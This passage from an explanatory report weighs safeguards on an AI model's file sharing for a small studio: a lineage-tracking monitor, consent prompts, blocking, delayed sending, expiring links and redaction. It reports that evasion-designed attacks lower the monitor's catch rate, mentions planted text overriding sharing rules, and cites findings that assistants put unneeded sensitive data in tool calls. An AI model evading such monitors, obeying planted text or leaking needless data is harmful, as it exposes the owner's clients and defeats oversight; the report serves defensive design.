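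The monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without lineage (the links between files), it caught 48, and without any memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. Attacks designed to evade the monitor lowered the count from 69 to 60, but those attacks were set in advance, and a persistent attacker could keep adjusting.

The monitor also needs complete event data. With some events hidden, it caught only 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. That test is probably closer to the studio's situation, where the mail service, the file store and the assistant's operator each have data on only part of the work.

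To estimate roughly how the gate and the screen could work together, suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 shares, 10 of which break an instruction, and the rates from both tests hold.

| Method | Bad shares that go through | Legitimate shares stopped | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt every time | 5.5 | 83 | 1,000 |
| Consent ledger every time | 2.4 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Monitor blocks violations and unknowns | 0.6 | 58 | 0 |
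| Monitor flags them, and the owner decides with the consent ledger | 2.9 | 8 | 67 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the rates come from different tests and the requests that the monitor flags may be harder to judge than average. Based on them, asking the owner about every share seems a poor use of her time. In this illustration, letting her overrule the monitor saves about 50 legitimate shares but lets through about two more bad ones. The researchers propose sending her the unknown cases and telling her what evidence is missing. For a clear violation, the gateway could block the share until she changes her original instruction, which is harder to do by reflex than tapping "approve".

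### Alternatives to asking

The simplest alternative is to block all sharing outside the studio. The owner would then have no confirmation prompts to tire of, and planted text couldn't override the rule. But her accountant is an outsider, so she would need a list of exceptions, and the block wouldn't stop report.csv because its recipient would be on that list. Blocking by file works better than blocking by recipient. A rule that the ledger and anything copied from it must never leave the studio would stop report.csv if the lineage record is complete, but the owner would also need a safe way to share the totals.

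Delayed sending, described earlier for email, gives her a chance to cancel. The "cancel" button should be on her phone, where an assistant with access to her mailbox can't remove it. If the delay lasts an hour, the gateway can also run slower checks, such as comparing the file's contents with her instruction. A delay does little harm when she is sending monthly accounts, but it could lose her a contract if a bid is due at noon. It also doesn't help if she never looks, or if she sees "report.csv" and assumes it contains totals. For a shared folder, the gateway has to delay the change in permissions, because access otherwise begins at once.

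Expiring access limits the damage from forgotten links. According to Google, an end date on Drive can be at most a year away and apply only to named users and groups. An open link, usually the riskiest way to share, can't have one, so the gateway would have to delete that permission itself when access should end. If a file in a shared drive inherits its access from a folder, the gateway has to change the folder's permissions instead. Ending access doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

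Redaction removes sensitive details before the assistant shares a file. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measured how often assistants include data that a task doesn't need. Across 20 realistic tasks, 81–88% of the tool calls by several commercial models contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item. Telling the models to protect privacy helped, but even in the best case, with the now outdated GPT-4o, more than a third of calls still contained one. *ToolMinimize* therefore rewrites each call before the tool runs.

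Software that looks for details to remove can miss some, such as a client's name in a comment or on a hidden sheet. For the studio's errand, it is safer to build a new file from only the permitted details. A short program could add up each month's invoices and write the twelve totals to a file, which the assistant would only have to attach. The owner would still have to check that the totals are harmless, because the total for a month with only one client would reveal that client's bill.
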